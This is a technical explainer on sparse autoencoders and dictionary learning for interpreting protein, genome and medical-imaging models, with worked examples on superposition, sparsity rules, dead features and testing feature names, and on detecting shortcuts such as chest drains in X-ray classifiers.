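# Sparse dictionary learning for explaining AI models in science and medicine

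## Black-box models in science and medicine, and three ways to explain them

Sparse dictionary learning rewrites the numbers in each internal state of a neural network as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. Researchers hope each entry stands for one recognisable thing, such as a binding site on a protein or a tube in a chest X-ray. Vision scientists developed the idea in the 1990s, language model researchers adopted it in 2023, and since 2024 it has spread to networks that work on proteins, genomes, cells, medical scans and wildlife photographs. Scientists and doctors want to use it to check why a model gives the answers it gives, and to find out whether the model has learned something about nature that nobody has described yet.

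### What the models compute

Most of these networks are foundation models, which a developer trains once on a large amount of unlabelled data and other people reuse for many tasks. A protein language model such as ESM-2 takes in a protein as a string of amino acids, called residues, and gives a probability for every possible residue at each masked position. AlphaFold and Boltz-2 also take in these strings, but they predict the three-dimensional positions of the atoms. Boltz-2 also estimates how tightly a small molecule binds to the protein. Evo 2 takes in a stretch of DNA and gives probabilities for the next base. Single-cell models take in the activity of thousands of genes in one cell and fill in masked values. Image models turn a photograph or scan into a list of numbers that summarises it, and a hospital can then train a small classifier on these lists using its own labelled cases.

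A neural network has a stack of layers between its input and output. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer below, multiplies it by weights learned in training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the new list to the layer above. The list computed at one layer for one piece of input, such as a residue, a DNA base or a patch of an image, is called an activation. Each number in it is the output of one neuron, which papers on medical images often call a "channel". *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) divides every photograph into 256 patches, so each photograph gives 256 activations at each layer.

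In *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) explain to clinicians that anyone who has a model's weights can record its activations as it runs, without changing the output. The model is still a black box because a person can't tell what a list of a thousand numbers means by looking at it.

### Good predictions without reasons

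A classifier can take a chest X-ray and output a probability of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, so many of the positive X-rays in public datasets show a drain. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) report that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a classifier trained on one such dataset, NIH-CXR14. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The patients without a drain include those whom nobody has treated yet, and an alarm would be most useful for them.

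The model's output was a single probability, which would not have warned a doctor of this. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues caught the problem because they thought of drains and had labels for them. Models can rely on other objects in the same way. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model asked to sort normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. A concept named "wiring" was among the concepts the model relied on most, and the X-rays that activated it strongly showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, which are signs that a doctor already suspected illness.

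Biologists face a related difficulty with protein structure predictors, which reach high accuracy although nobody wrote the laws of physics or chemistry into them. *PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis et al., 2026) points out that this leaves open how much the models have captured the physics of folding and how much they rely on patterns in already solved structures. The answer matters for proteins unlike any in the training data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) argues that a network that outperforms every human-designed tool for a scientific problem probably represents something about the world that humans do not know.

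### Saliency maps, probes and sparse dictionaries

A **saliency map** scores each part of an input by how much it mattered for one output. A common version uses gradients to estimate, for each pixel, how much the pneumothorax probability would change if that pixel changed slightly. Other versions alter or delete parts of the input and run the model again. The user needs only the X-ray and the output to be explained. Suppose the map for a positive X-ray is brightest over the upper left chest. That area may contain both the edge of the collapsed lung and the drain, and the map cannot show which one mattered because it scores only locations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, that such methods identify influential regions but do not reveal how the model represents them in its activations or uses them from layer to layer.

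A **probe** tests whether a model's activations encode a concept the user has already chosen. For the drain, the user would label a set of X-rays as "drain" or "no drain", record the activation *a* at one layer for each, and fit a small classifier to predict the label from *a*. The classifier is usually a logistic regression, which computes *w·a + b* and turns the result into a probability. If the probe scores well on new images, that layer holds information about drains.

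Probes often detect attributes that the model was not trained to predict. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports that probes on the activations of RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray model, predicted patients' sex, age and race with AUROCs of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.78. But a model may carry information that it does not use. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), sex and race were clearly visible in the activations of a disease detector, while its disease outputs showed no obvious pattern by either. This result comes from looking at scatter plots of 3,000 patients, so it suggests but does not prove that the detector did not use sex or race.

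Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 probes at successive depths of MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and medical text, and trained each probe to detect disease. For pneumothorax, the last probe scored 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without, a far smaller gap than Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found. The probes' confidence on positive images rose sharply only in the last few blocks of the network, which Pedersen and colleagues consider consistent with the model using a small local object, such as a drain, as a shortcut. This evidence is weak, because confidence might also rise late for the disease itself, and none of the probes was trained to detect drains. The drain labels were also unreliable. A program had assigned the labels for the negative images, and three of the five images that the team inspected showed a drain despite being labeled "no drain".

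With a **sparse dictionary** the user names nothing beforehand. The user records activations for a large number of unlabelled X-rays and looks for a list of directions *d₁, d₂, …, dₙ* such that each activation is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them:

*a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ*, with most of the weights *fᵢ* equal to zero.

Researchers usually find the list of directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network whose encoder computes the weights and whose decoder holds the directions. Its training balances accurate reconstruction against keeping the number of non-zero weights small. A feature is one direction together with its weight on each input. To find out what a feature represents, the user looks at the X-rays on which its weight is largest. If the pneumothorax classifier represents drains, we would hope to find a feature whose top images all show a drain, and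 perhaps another for a marker or cable that nobody had thought to label.

Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *CXR-LanIC*, tried something close to this on a chest X-ray classifier. They used transcoders, relatives of the SAE that rebuild one set of activations from another, and kept about 5,000 of 1.5 million candidate features. They classed 400 of these as medical devices and 500 as image artefacts, so the method can find features for hardware without hardware labels. It is uncertain how clean these features are. Tang and colleagues had not yet named them or had radiologists check them. Their transcoders also received the text of the radiology report with the image, so a "device" feature may respond partly to the word "drain" in the report.

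Beattie and colleagues describe probing as confirmation and dictionary learning as discovery. A probe can only confirm or reject a concept that somebody proposed, whereas a dictionary can find one that nobody did. But the user has to work out what the dictionary's features mean, and the concept they want may be missing. According to Sharkey and colleagues, SAEs more often than not lack a small set of features for a given useful concept. So if a hospital finds no drain feature, its classifier may still rely on drains.

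### Why not read the neurons one by one?

A dictionary is needed because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and neuroscientists have found the same behaviour in biological neurons. Early researchers hoped that every neuron would stand for one thing, and some neurons in image networks do, such as those that respond to curves. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) thought such neurons were rare in large language models.

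Under the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions at almost right angles grows exponentially with *d*. If two concepts have almost perpendicular directions, the presence of one barely affects the reading of the other. If each concept is also rare, the two seldom occur together, so they rarely interfere.

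Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny network trained to compress five concepts of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a concept at full strength also produces a false reading of cos 72°, about 0.31, for each neighbour. The false reading for the two far corners is about −0.81, which the network's last step sets to zero because it is negative. Each of the two neurons helps represent nearly all five concepts.

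*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes what a network gains from superposition using three numbers: *k*, the most concepts present at once; *d*, the number of neurons; and *n*, the number of concepts. Superposition applies when *k* is much smaller than *d*, and *d* is much smaller than *n*. For example, 1,000 concepts with at most three present at a time allow about 167 million combinations. If a network has only a hundred neurons to represent them, it cannot give each concept its own neuron.

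All this shows that superposition can happen, but not that it explains the polysemantic neurons of real models. Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the superposition hypothesis is true or only useful in practice, and note that some networks represent certain concepts in ways that no single direction captures.

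Individual neurons are sometimes informative. *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders* (2026) reports an experiment on PILLAR-0, a model for CT scans with 1,152 channels in its final summary. For each of 18 chest findings, the researchers ranked the channels by how well each one alone separated scans with the finding from scans without it. On 1,564 test scans, the best single channel gave a mean AUROC of 0.752, the best ten gave 0.798, and all 1,152 together gave 0.793. These results do not refute superposition, because related findings shared channels and a channel that helps to detect one finding may respond to much else. But they do suggest that researchers with a new medical model should examine its individual neurons before training a dictionary.

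### From vision science to scientific models

Sparse dictionary learning predates the superposition hypothesis that now motivates it. In 1996 the vision scientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of small image patterns that could rebuild patches of natural photographs, using only a few patterns for each patch. The resulting patterns resembled short edges at particular places and angles, much like the stimuli to which cells in the primary visual cortex respond. In a 1997 paper they allowed more patterns than the patch had dimensions, as a dictionary must have if superposition is real. Computer scientists then found faster algorithms, and by 2011 Andrew Ng's lecture notes included the sparse autoencoder.

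In 2023 two groups, led by Hoagy Cunningham and Trenton Bricken, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations of language models and found features that were easier to interpret than neurons. Barez and colleagues write that by mid-2024 the method worked on models with billions of parameters. Scientific uses followed within months. In *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on chest radiographs and composed radiology reports from descriptions of its features. Elana Simon and James Zou applied the method to a protein language model in November 2024, and the Evo 2 paper extended it to genomes in 2025.

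### Four levels of discovery

Papers in this literature use the word "discover" for many kinds of claims. Tang and colleagues, for instance, write that they "discover" thousands of patterns, though no radiologist has yet examined them. Beattie and colleagues are more careful. They test whether their features recover anatomical parts and wing markings that biologists already know, because nobody can check a truly new finding against known answers, and they leave new findings to future work. Claims about nature made with a sparse dictionary fall into four levels.

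| Level | What the researchers have | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery | A feature that matches something already in a database or textbook | A feature of Boltz-2 that is active on disulfide bonds listed in the protein database UniProt (Migliorini and colleagues) |
| Candidate finding | A pattern, new to science, that a feature suggests and that nobody has tested on independent data or by experiment | A hypothetical feature that marks a fold in the lung lining which no textbook links to pneumothorax |
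| Finding tested on independent data | The same pattern in data that played no part in training the model, training the dictionary or choosing the feature | The same fold, more common in pneumothorax patients at a second hospital |
| Finding confirmed by experiment | The predicted result after someone has changed the molecule, cell or organism itself | A hypothetical mutation at a residue that a feature marks, which weakens binding as predicted |

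Rediscovering known biology is a useful check on a dictionary, because one that misses disulfide bonds deserves little trust elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about features that match nothing known, since those may be new biology, noise or a quirk of the dataset.

Ablation, in which a researcher removes a feature from the activations and measures how the model's output changes, does not bring a finding to the fourth level, because it is an experiment on the network and not on the patient or the protein. It is the right experiment for an audit, though. Doctors already know that chest drains accompany pneumothorax, but if a hospital removes the drain feature and its classifier's score drops sharply, the hospital learns that the classifier relies on that feature. This result still concerns only how the model works. Metzger and colleagues accordingly class SAEs as auditing tools, whose features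 can expose a possible failure but cannot establish that a recommendation is correct or safe.

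## Training a sparse dictionary on a model's activations

To train a sparse dictionary, a researcher picks a model, a layer and a unit of input, and records the activations. The researcher then decides how many features the sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have and how many can be active at once, trains it, and measures how well it reconstructs the activations. Each of these choices affects which features the SAE learns.

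### Choosing the layer and the unit

A dictionary covers a single layer, and other layers of the same model may hold different concepts. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) trained separate dictionaries at layers 2, 4 and 6 of ESM2-8M, a small model with six layers, and tested whether the local shape of a protein's backbone predicted where each feature was active. Among the features with a statistically significant link to shape, shape predicted activity at least moderately well (an area under the precision-recall curve above 0.3) for 5% at layer 2, 18% at layer 4 and 8% at layer 6. This favours a middle layer for studying protein shape, although the dictionaries also differed in how many features they kept active, which may explain part of the gap.

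Papers often give little reason for the layer they train the dictionary on. The preprint *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* says it used layer 26 because "most features of interest were represented at this point", but a reader commented that the supporting figure did not seem to show this. The choice is easier in an audit. If a hospital's classifier takes the activations of an image model's last layer as input, the dictionary should be trained on those activations.

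Each training activation usually represents a single residue, DNA base or image patch. A dictionary trained on one summary activation per image can show that a drain is present but not where it is. When the question concerns a whole gene or patient, however, the user must combine each feature's many weights into one. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (Guntoro, Dack and colleagues, 2026) averaged each feature over a gene and up to 2,000 bases on either side. A feature active only inside a 1,000-base gene could shrink to a fifth of its strength in that average. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but the result can then depend on one stray base.

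Structure predictors such as Boltz-2 pose a further problem because they also store an activation for every pair of residues, which makes 90,000 pairs for a protein of 300 residues. Migliorini and colleagues therefore compressed the table of pairs into a short summary for each residue, joined each summary to the residue's own activation, and trained one set of features to rebuild both kinds of activation.

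Setlur and colleagues recorded activations for 50,000 proteins from SwissProt, the expert-reviewed part of UniProt. They trained on about 12 million residues from these proteins and set others aside to measure the fit. Larger models need far more storage. An Evo 2 activation has 4,096 numbers, so at two bytes per number, the activations for a bacterial genome of five million bases take up 41 gigabytes.

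### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The encoder takes an activation *a* and computes a score for every feature:

*s = W(a − b) + c*

Here *b* is a list as long as the activation, *W* is a matrix with one row per feature, and *c* holds one number per feature. A sparsity rule *σ* then sets most scores to zero, which gives the weights *f = σ(s)*. The decoder then forms the weighted sum introduced earlier:

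*â = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ*

This is the form in Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. Setlur and colleagues leave out the subtraction of *b* in the encoder. Their sparsity rule is the ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and keeps positive ones, and their training minimises this loss:

*‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)*

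The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to the total weight, and *λ* sets its strength. Training starts from arbitrary parameter values. Each step computes the loss on a batch of activations and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Setlur and colleagues ran 500,000 steps for each layer, with 1,024 to 4,096 residues per batch, in about five hours on A100 graphics processors.

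After every step they also rescaled each direction to length 1. Otherwise, training could double all the directions and halve all the weights, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

### Why the encoder must be learned

It might seem that the decoder's directions are enough, since the dot product of an activation with a direction measures how far the activation points that way. A small example shows what goes wrong. Take the activation *a* = (3, 4), set *b* to zero, and let the dictionary hold three directions:

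| Direction | Dot product with (3, 4) |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |
| (0, 1) | 4 |

If we keep only the largest dot product, the reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is exact. If we keep the two largest, it is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 8), with a squared error of 16. Keeping all three gives (6, 8), with a squared error of 25. The reconstruction gets worse as we add features because their directions overlap. The entry (0.6, 0.8) supplies the 4 in the second position, and (0, 1) supplies it again.

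One remedy is to select the features first and then solve for the weights that fit best together. For the last two directions, those weights are 5 and 0, and the error disappears. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) describes an older algorithm that alternates between selecting and solving, which is slow on large datasets. The paper also proves that dot products select the right features if the directions overlap little enough. For *k* active features with equal weights, the proof requires that no two directions have a dot product above 1/(2*k*). This limit is 0.25 for two active features, and the directions in our example overlap by 0.8. For 64 active features, the limit is 0.008. A protein dictionary described below has 16,384 directions in 2,560 dimensions, and any dictionary of that size must have at least one pair that overlaps by about 0.018 or more, which is above the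 limit for 64 features. Dot products may still select the right features for many inputs, because the proof covers the worst case, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

A learned encoder has its own row in *W* for each feature, and that row can differ from the feature's direction. In the example, training could change the first row to (1, −3/4) and the third to (−4/3, 1). Both rows would then give a score of 0 on (3, 4), and the second row would still give 5, so keeping two features would add no error. The third row would also still give the correct score of 2 on the activation (0, 2), which contains only the third direction.

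Even a learned encoder of this kind makes mistakes. The direction (0.6, 0.8) lies between the other two, so any row whose score increases along it also has a score that increases along at least one of the others. The second row scores 1.6 on (0, 2), where it should score 0. Training can still look for rows and directions that work well together on average over the recorded activations.

### L1, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

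SAE designs differ mainly in how they make the weights sparse. The simplest method is an L1 penalty, which allows more active features for complicated inputs than for simple ones. But the user can control the number of active features only indirectly, by trying different values of *λ*. The penalty also makes weights too small. If one feature with a true weight of 5 accounts for the whole activation, the loss is (5 − *f*)² + *λf*, which is lowest at *f* = 5 − *λ*/2, or 4 when *λ* = 2.

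**TopK** keeps the *k* highest positive scores and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, so the weights do not shrink, and the user chooses the number of active features directly. This makes it easy to compare models at equal sparsity, so Simon and colleagues use it for most of their experiments. Its weakness is that it allows every input the same number of active features, whether the input is a residue in an enzyme's active site or one in a flexible tail.

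**BatchTopK** applies the limit to a whole batch. With 1,000 residues in the batch and *k* = 64, it keeps the 64,000 highest scores across the batch, so one residue may use 100 features and another 20. After training, a fixed cut-off usually replaces this batch-wide limit, since otherwise a protein's features would depend on which other proteins were in the batch. The average number of active features can then change on data unlike the training data.

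**JumpReLU** gives each feature its own learned threshold. It leaves scores above the threshold unchanged and sets scores below it to zero. In the example above, a threshold of 4.5 on every dot product would keep the 5 and remove the 3 and the 4. Separate thresholds suit a dictionary in which some features are faint and others strong. JumpReLU is harder to train because a tiny change in a threshold usually changes no output, so the threshold's gradient is usually zero and developers have to use an approximate one.

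TopK or BatchTopK seems easier for a first dictionary on a scientific model, because the user sets the sparsity directly instead of tuning a penalty to reach it.

### Choosing size and sparsity

No formula gives the right number of features. The two ESM2-8M dictionaries in the table below have 32 times as many features as the activation has numbers, and dictionaries for larger models have smaller ratios. In *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026) trained theirs on a version of ESM2-8M they had adapted to predict the melting temperature of nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used the dictionary for ESMC 6B, a much larger protein model, to predict enzyme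 function. The model page *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed* offers a BatchTopK dictionary for Evo 2, trained on DNA from simple and complex organisms.

| Model and source | Layer | Unit | Numbers per activation | Features | Active features per unit | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2-8M (Setlur and colleagues) | 2, 4 and 6 | Residue | 320 | 10,240 | 335, 252 and 727 on average | L1 |
| ESM2-8M adapted to nanobodies (Murakami and colleagues) | 6 | Residue | 320 | 10,240 | About 100 | L1 |
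| ESMC 6B (Hu and colleagues) | 60 | Residue | 2,560 | 16,384 | 64 | TopK |
| Evo 2 7B (Guntoro and colleagues) | 26 | Base | 4,096 | 32,768 | Varies around an average | BatchTopK |

The sparsity level affects what kind of features a dictionary learns. When Makhzani and Frey trained dictionaries on images of handwritten digits, allowing *k* = 100 active features per image produced small local fragments. Lowering *k* to 40 produced longer pen strokes, because each feature had to cover more of the digit. A biologist who wants features for whole protein domains may therefore need a lower *k* than one who wants features for single binding residues.

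Migliorini and colleagues made the choice of dictionary size less critical by using a nested loss, known as a Matryoshka loss. They used three nested groups of features, the largest being the full dictionary, and each group had to rebuild the activation by itself. This pushes broad, common patterns into the smallest group and leaves the details to the features added in the larger ones.

### Measuring the fit

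The first measure is the **variance explained**. It compares the squared error of the SAE with the error of a guess that always returns the average activation:

*1 − (sum of ‖a − â‖²) / (sum of ‖a − average‖²)*

A perfect SAE scores 1 and the constant guess scores 0. Setlur and colleagues' dictionaries scored 0.92 at layers 2 and 4, and 0.96 at layer 6, on proteins outside the training set.

The missing 8% might be noise, or it might be information the model uses in a rare but important case. The second measure therefore tests how much worse the model's predictions become when the user replaces one layer's activations with their reconstructions and runs the remaining layers. A common scale is the **loss recovered**, where 100% means the model predicts as well as it does with the original activations, and 0% means it predicts as badly as it does with zeros in their place. Setlur and colleagues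 report 99.3% at layers 2 and 4 and 100% at layer 6. Replacing a whole layer's activations with zeros makes most models' predictions very poor, so a high percentage is easier to reach than it sounds. For a medical classifier, the AUROC before and after the replacement, including on the rare cases, is more informative.

Both measures improve when more features are active, so they are hard to interpret without that number. Layer 6 had the best fit, but it used 727 active features per residue to represent an activation of only 320 numbers. A dictionary that listed each neuron twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, would rebuild every activation perfectly with at most 320 active entries. The layer 6 code is sparse relative to its 10,240 features, but it uses more numbers than the activation it is supposed to simplify. The selection method probably contributed to this, because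 Setlur and colleagues searched over settings, including *λ*, for the highest loss recovered and did not limit the number of active features. A fairer procedure would first fix a range for the number of active features and then choose the best fit within it. Judging whether a good fit means the features are real would also require comparing the dictionary with random and simpler ones.

### Features that never fire

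A dead feature is zero on every input. It wastes space in the dictionary, and ordinary training cannot repair it directly because it has no effect on the loss and its encoder row receives no gradient. Simon and colleagues found almost no dead features when they trained an SAE on the language model GPT-2, but 72% were dead when they trained an identical SAE on AlphaFold 3. In the protein model ESM3, 20% to 80% of features were dead, depending on the layer.

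They traced most of this to activation outliers, which are positions in the activation that hold a large and nearly constant value on every input. Suppose one position is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A feature whose encoder row starts with 0.01 at that position gets about +10 from it on every input and always fires, while one that starts with −0.01 gets about −10 and never fires. The random starting value therefore determines whether the feature fires, whatever the input.

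The severity of the problem depends on *γ*, the length of the average activation divided by the length of the list of standard deviations. For an SAE with a ReLU, if 100,000 inputs are available to wake a feature up, the expected share that is dead before training begins is

*Φ(−4.26/γ)*

where *Φ* is the cumulative probability of the normal distribution. This gives almost none at *γ* = 1, about 30% at *γ* = 8, and at most half, since about half of the random rows point towards the average and half away from it. TopK is worse, because the features that point most strongly towards the average win the competition on every input. With 8,192 features and *k* = 64, up to 99.2% can start dead. The formulas assume well-behaved distributions, but across 454 combinations of real models and layers, *γ* ranked the initial death rates well, with rank correlations of 0.82 for the ReLU and 0.89 for TopK.

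Centring the activations fixes this with little computation. If *b* starts at the average activation instead of at zero, the constant offset is removed before the encoder computes any score. (Simon and colleagues prefer the geometric median, which extreme values affect less.) At one layer of ESM3, about 75% of features were dead at the end of ordinary training. An auxiliary loss, which trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss, reduced this to about 25%, and centring kept it near zero. Centring also produced better features. A centred dictionary of 2,048 features matched 100 of 187 known protein concepts, while an uncentred one of 8,192 matched 73.

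Centring alone did not prevent dead features in Evo 1, the predecessor of Evo 2. Four of its 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, so only features aligned with those few directions can rank among the top *k*. Whitening, which rescales the activations so that every component has equal variance, removed the dead features. But it also makes the squared error count low-variance directions, including noise, as much as high-variance ones, so it is best used only when needed. Features can also die during training if the learning rate or the sparsity penalty is too high. Makhzani and Frey prevented this by starting with 100 active features and gradually lowering the number to 15.

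### One concept spread over many features

A large dictionary often has several features where a biologist would expect one. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) found a group of features that had similar directions and all fired on the binding site of kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. One was active on the helix and sheet just before the catalytic loop, and others on different spots near the loop. Setlur and colleagues found four features that all matched the label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", each active on a different part of the domain.

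Researchers call this feature splitting. It can reveal real substructure, as it may have done in both cases, but the sparsity penalty can also produce it where no substructure exists. In the toy example, suppose the model has two separate concepts with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which often occur together as (3, 4). The dictionary can rebuild (3, 4) exactly with weights 3 and 4, for an L1 penalty proportional to 7, or with the single entry (0.6, 0.8) at weight 5, for a penalty proportional to 5. Under TopK, the second option uses one active entry instead of two. Both methods therefore favor adding an entry for the combination, and the first concept then appears under one feature when it occurs alone and under another when it occurs with the second.

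Feature splitting matters most when someone removes a feature to see what the model relies on. A hospital that ablates a drain feature may see only a small drop in the classifier's score because two other features still represent the drain. Finding features with similar directions, or with similar images that activate them most, and removing them together is safer. Because several features can represent one concept, counting the features that match known biology does not give the number of concepts the model has learned.

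### Small and unbalanced datasets

Setlur and colleagues trained their dictionary on about 1,200 residues per feature. Many scientific datasets are far smaller, and a dictionary with nearly as many features as examples can use separate features for individual examples. Makhzani and Frey saw a mild form of this early in training, when a few features each came to represent a group of images and the rest stopped updating.

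When labelled data are scarce, the simplest solution is to train the SAE on a larger unlabelled collection, since it needs no labels. Murakami and colleagues had melting temperatures for only 522 training nanobodies, so they trained their dictionary on 100,000 unlabelled nanobody sequences. They first grouped sequences that were at least 70% identical, so that large families of near-copies would not dominate. Grouping similar sequences is also useful when measuring the fit. Setlur and colleagues drew their training proteins at random, so their held-out proteins probably include close relatives of the training proteins, and the fit on a new protein family may be lower. In medicine, all the images of one patient should likewise be in the same set, either training or held-out.

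Another option is to reuse a published dictionary. Guntoro and colleagues applied the existing Evo 2 dictionary to 2,229 resistance genes. Anyone who does this should first measure how well the dictionary fits their own data, since it may have no feature for a concept that was absent from its training data. A published dictionary is also unlikely to fit a model that has since been retrained. Murakami and colleagues made a new dictionary for their adapted model, and they point out that its features are not independent of the temperature labels, because those labels had already shaped the activations.

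Imbalance can be a problem even in a large dataset. The loss is an average, so if a device appears in 10 of 10,000 X-rays, leaving out a feature for it barely increases the loss. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* addresses this problem for structural variants, which are large changes to a genome such as long insertions and deletions. It tested 31 combinations of dictionary size and sparsity on a sample of 5,000 variants with at least 100 from every category, then retrained the best combination on all 40,437. This ensured that rare categories were represented when the settings were chosen, but the final training set was still unbalanced. The largest dictionary tested had 32,768 features, more than six for every variant in the sample, and the best setting for 5,000 variants may not be the best for eight times as many. Oversampling rare cases in the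 final training too would give them more influence on the features, but the user would then have to return to the original data to estimate how often each feature occurs.

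## Naming the features and testing the names

A trained dictionary is a numbered list of directions without names. An expert can name a feature after looking at the inputs on which it is strongest, a program can match it to a database of annotations, or a language model can propose a description. In each case the name is a guess about when the feature fires. Researchers can test the guess by using the name to predict the feature's weights on inputs that weren't used to choose it.

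### Names from experts

Murakami and colleagues named their nanobody features by hand, and they write that interpreting features still relies heavily on manual expert analysis. An expert may recognise things that no database lists, but cannot review thousands of features. Naming a feature from its strongest examples can also mislead. The twenty X-rays that activate a feature most strongly may all show a drain, while thousands of others with any thin bright line activate it more weakly. "Drain" would then be the wrong name for most of the feature's activity.

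To test the name, a colleague can hold back some of the strong examples and mix them with weak ones and with inputs where the feature is inactive. A second expert, who knows only the name, marks where the feature should be active, and the team compares the marks with the feature's actual weights.

### Matching features to a database

For proteins, SwissProt lists which residues belong to binding sites, domains and other known structures, so a program can compare every feature with every label. Suppose a feature fires on 100 residues, 80 of which lie inside binding sites, and the binding sites total 200 residues. Then:

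- precision, the share of the feature's residues that are in binding sites, is 80/100 = 0.8
- recall, the share of binding-site residues that the feature finds, is 80/200 = 0.4
- F1, which combines the two, is 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4) ≈ 0.53

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a feature can't score well by firing everywhere. Calculating F1 requires deciding whether the feature fires on each residue, which means choosing a threshold for its weight. Simon and Zou rescaled each feature's weights to run from 0 to 1, tried five thresholds between 0 and 0.8, and kept the one with the highest F1.

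Recall may be low only because the annotation is broad. One of Simon and Zou's features fires on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. Its precision was perfect, but its recall was 0.011 because the annotated domains are hundreds of residues long. Simon and Zou therefore calculate recall by domain, counting a domain as found if the feature fires anywhere inside it. This raises the feature's recall to 1. In the worked example, if the 200 residues form 20 binding sites and the feature fires in 18 of them, recall rises to 0.9 and F1 to 0.85. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also modifies F1 to allow for broad annotations. The adjustment is generous because firing on one residue per domain is enough for full recall, so a high score supports the name "two conserved positions in tyrosine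 recombinases" better than "tyrosine recombinase domain".

What counts as a good score depends on how common the label is. Setlur and colleagues compared real scores with scores after random shuffling. For labels that apply to whole proteins, the typical shuffled F1 was about 0.5. For labels that apply to single residues, where a feature fires on about 1% of positions, the typical shuffled area under the precision-recall curve was 0.007. An F1 of 0.5 can therefore be strong evidence or no evidence, so a paper that reports it should also report the shuffled value.

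### Eight million comparisons

A dictionary of 16,384 features and a database of 500 concepts make 8,192,000 possible pairs. Even if no feature were related to any concept, a test with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 8,200 matches. Picking the highest-scoring feature for each concept makes this problem worse, because the highest of 16,384 scores is usually partly due to luck.

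One answer is to use a stricter threshold, most simply by dividing the usual 0.05 by the number of pairs, which gives about 6 in a billion. But it would take over 160 million shuffles per pair to show that a match is that unlikely.

Testing on held-out data is more practical. The user picks the matches on one half of the proteins and scores them again on the other half. If each of the 8.2 million pairs has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing by luck on each half, and the halves are independent, only about eight pairs will pass both by luck. Simon and Zou did this with 433 concepts and two sets of 25,000 proteins, and counted a match only if its F1 was above 0.5 in both. But they assigned proteins to the sets at random, so close relatives probably ended up in both. Setlur and colleagues reduced this problem in their own matching by grouping SwissProt proteins at 30% sequence identity and taking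 at most one from each group.

Setlur and colleagues also used a milder correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false matches among those accepted. With it, 93% of layer 4 features were significantly linked to the local shape of the protein, but shape was at least a moderately good predictor for only 18% of them. A significant link is unlikely to be luck, but it can still be too weak to justify a name, which should predict where the feature fires.

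### Descriptions from language models

Language models can describe features for which the database has no label. Simon and Zou tried this on 1,200 features. For each feature, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 40 proteins, ranging from those where the feature had zero weight to those where its weight was highest. They included each protein's database entry and the positions where the feature was active. Claude wrote a description of the feature, then used it to predict the feature's highest weight on each protein in a separate set. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72.

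This does test the descriptions on new inputs, but the test is lenient because Claude again received the database entries and had to predict only one number per protein. A description that named the right protein family could score well even if it was wrong about which residues matter.

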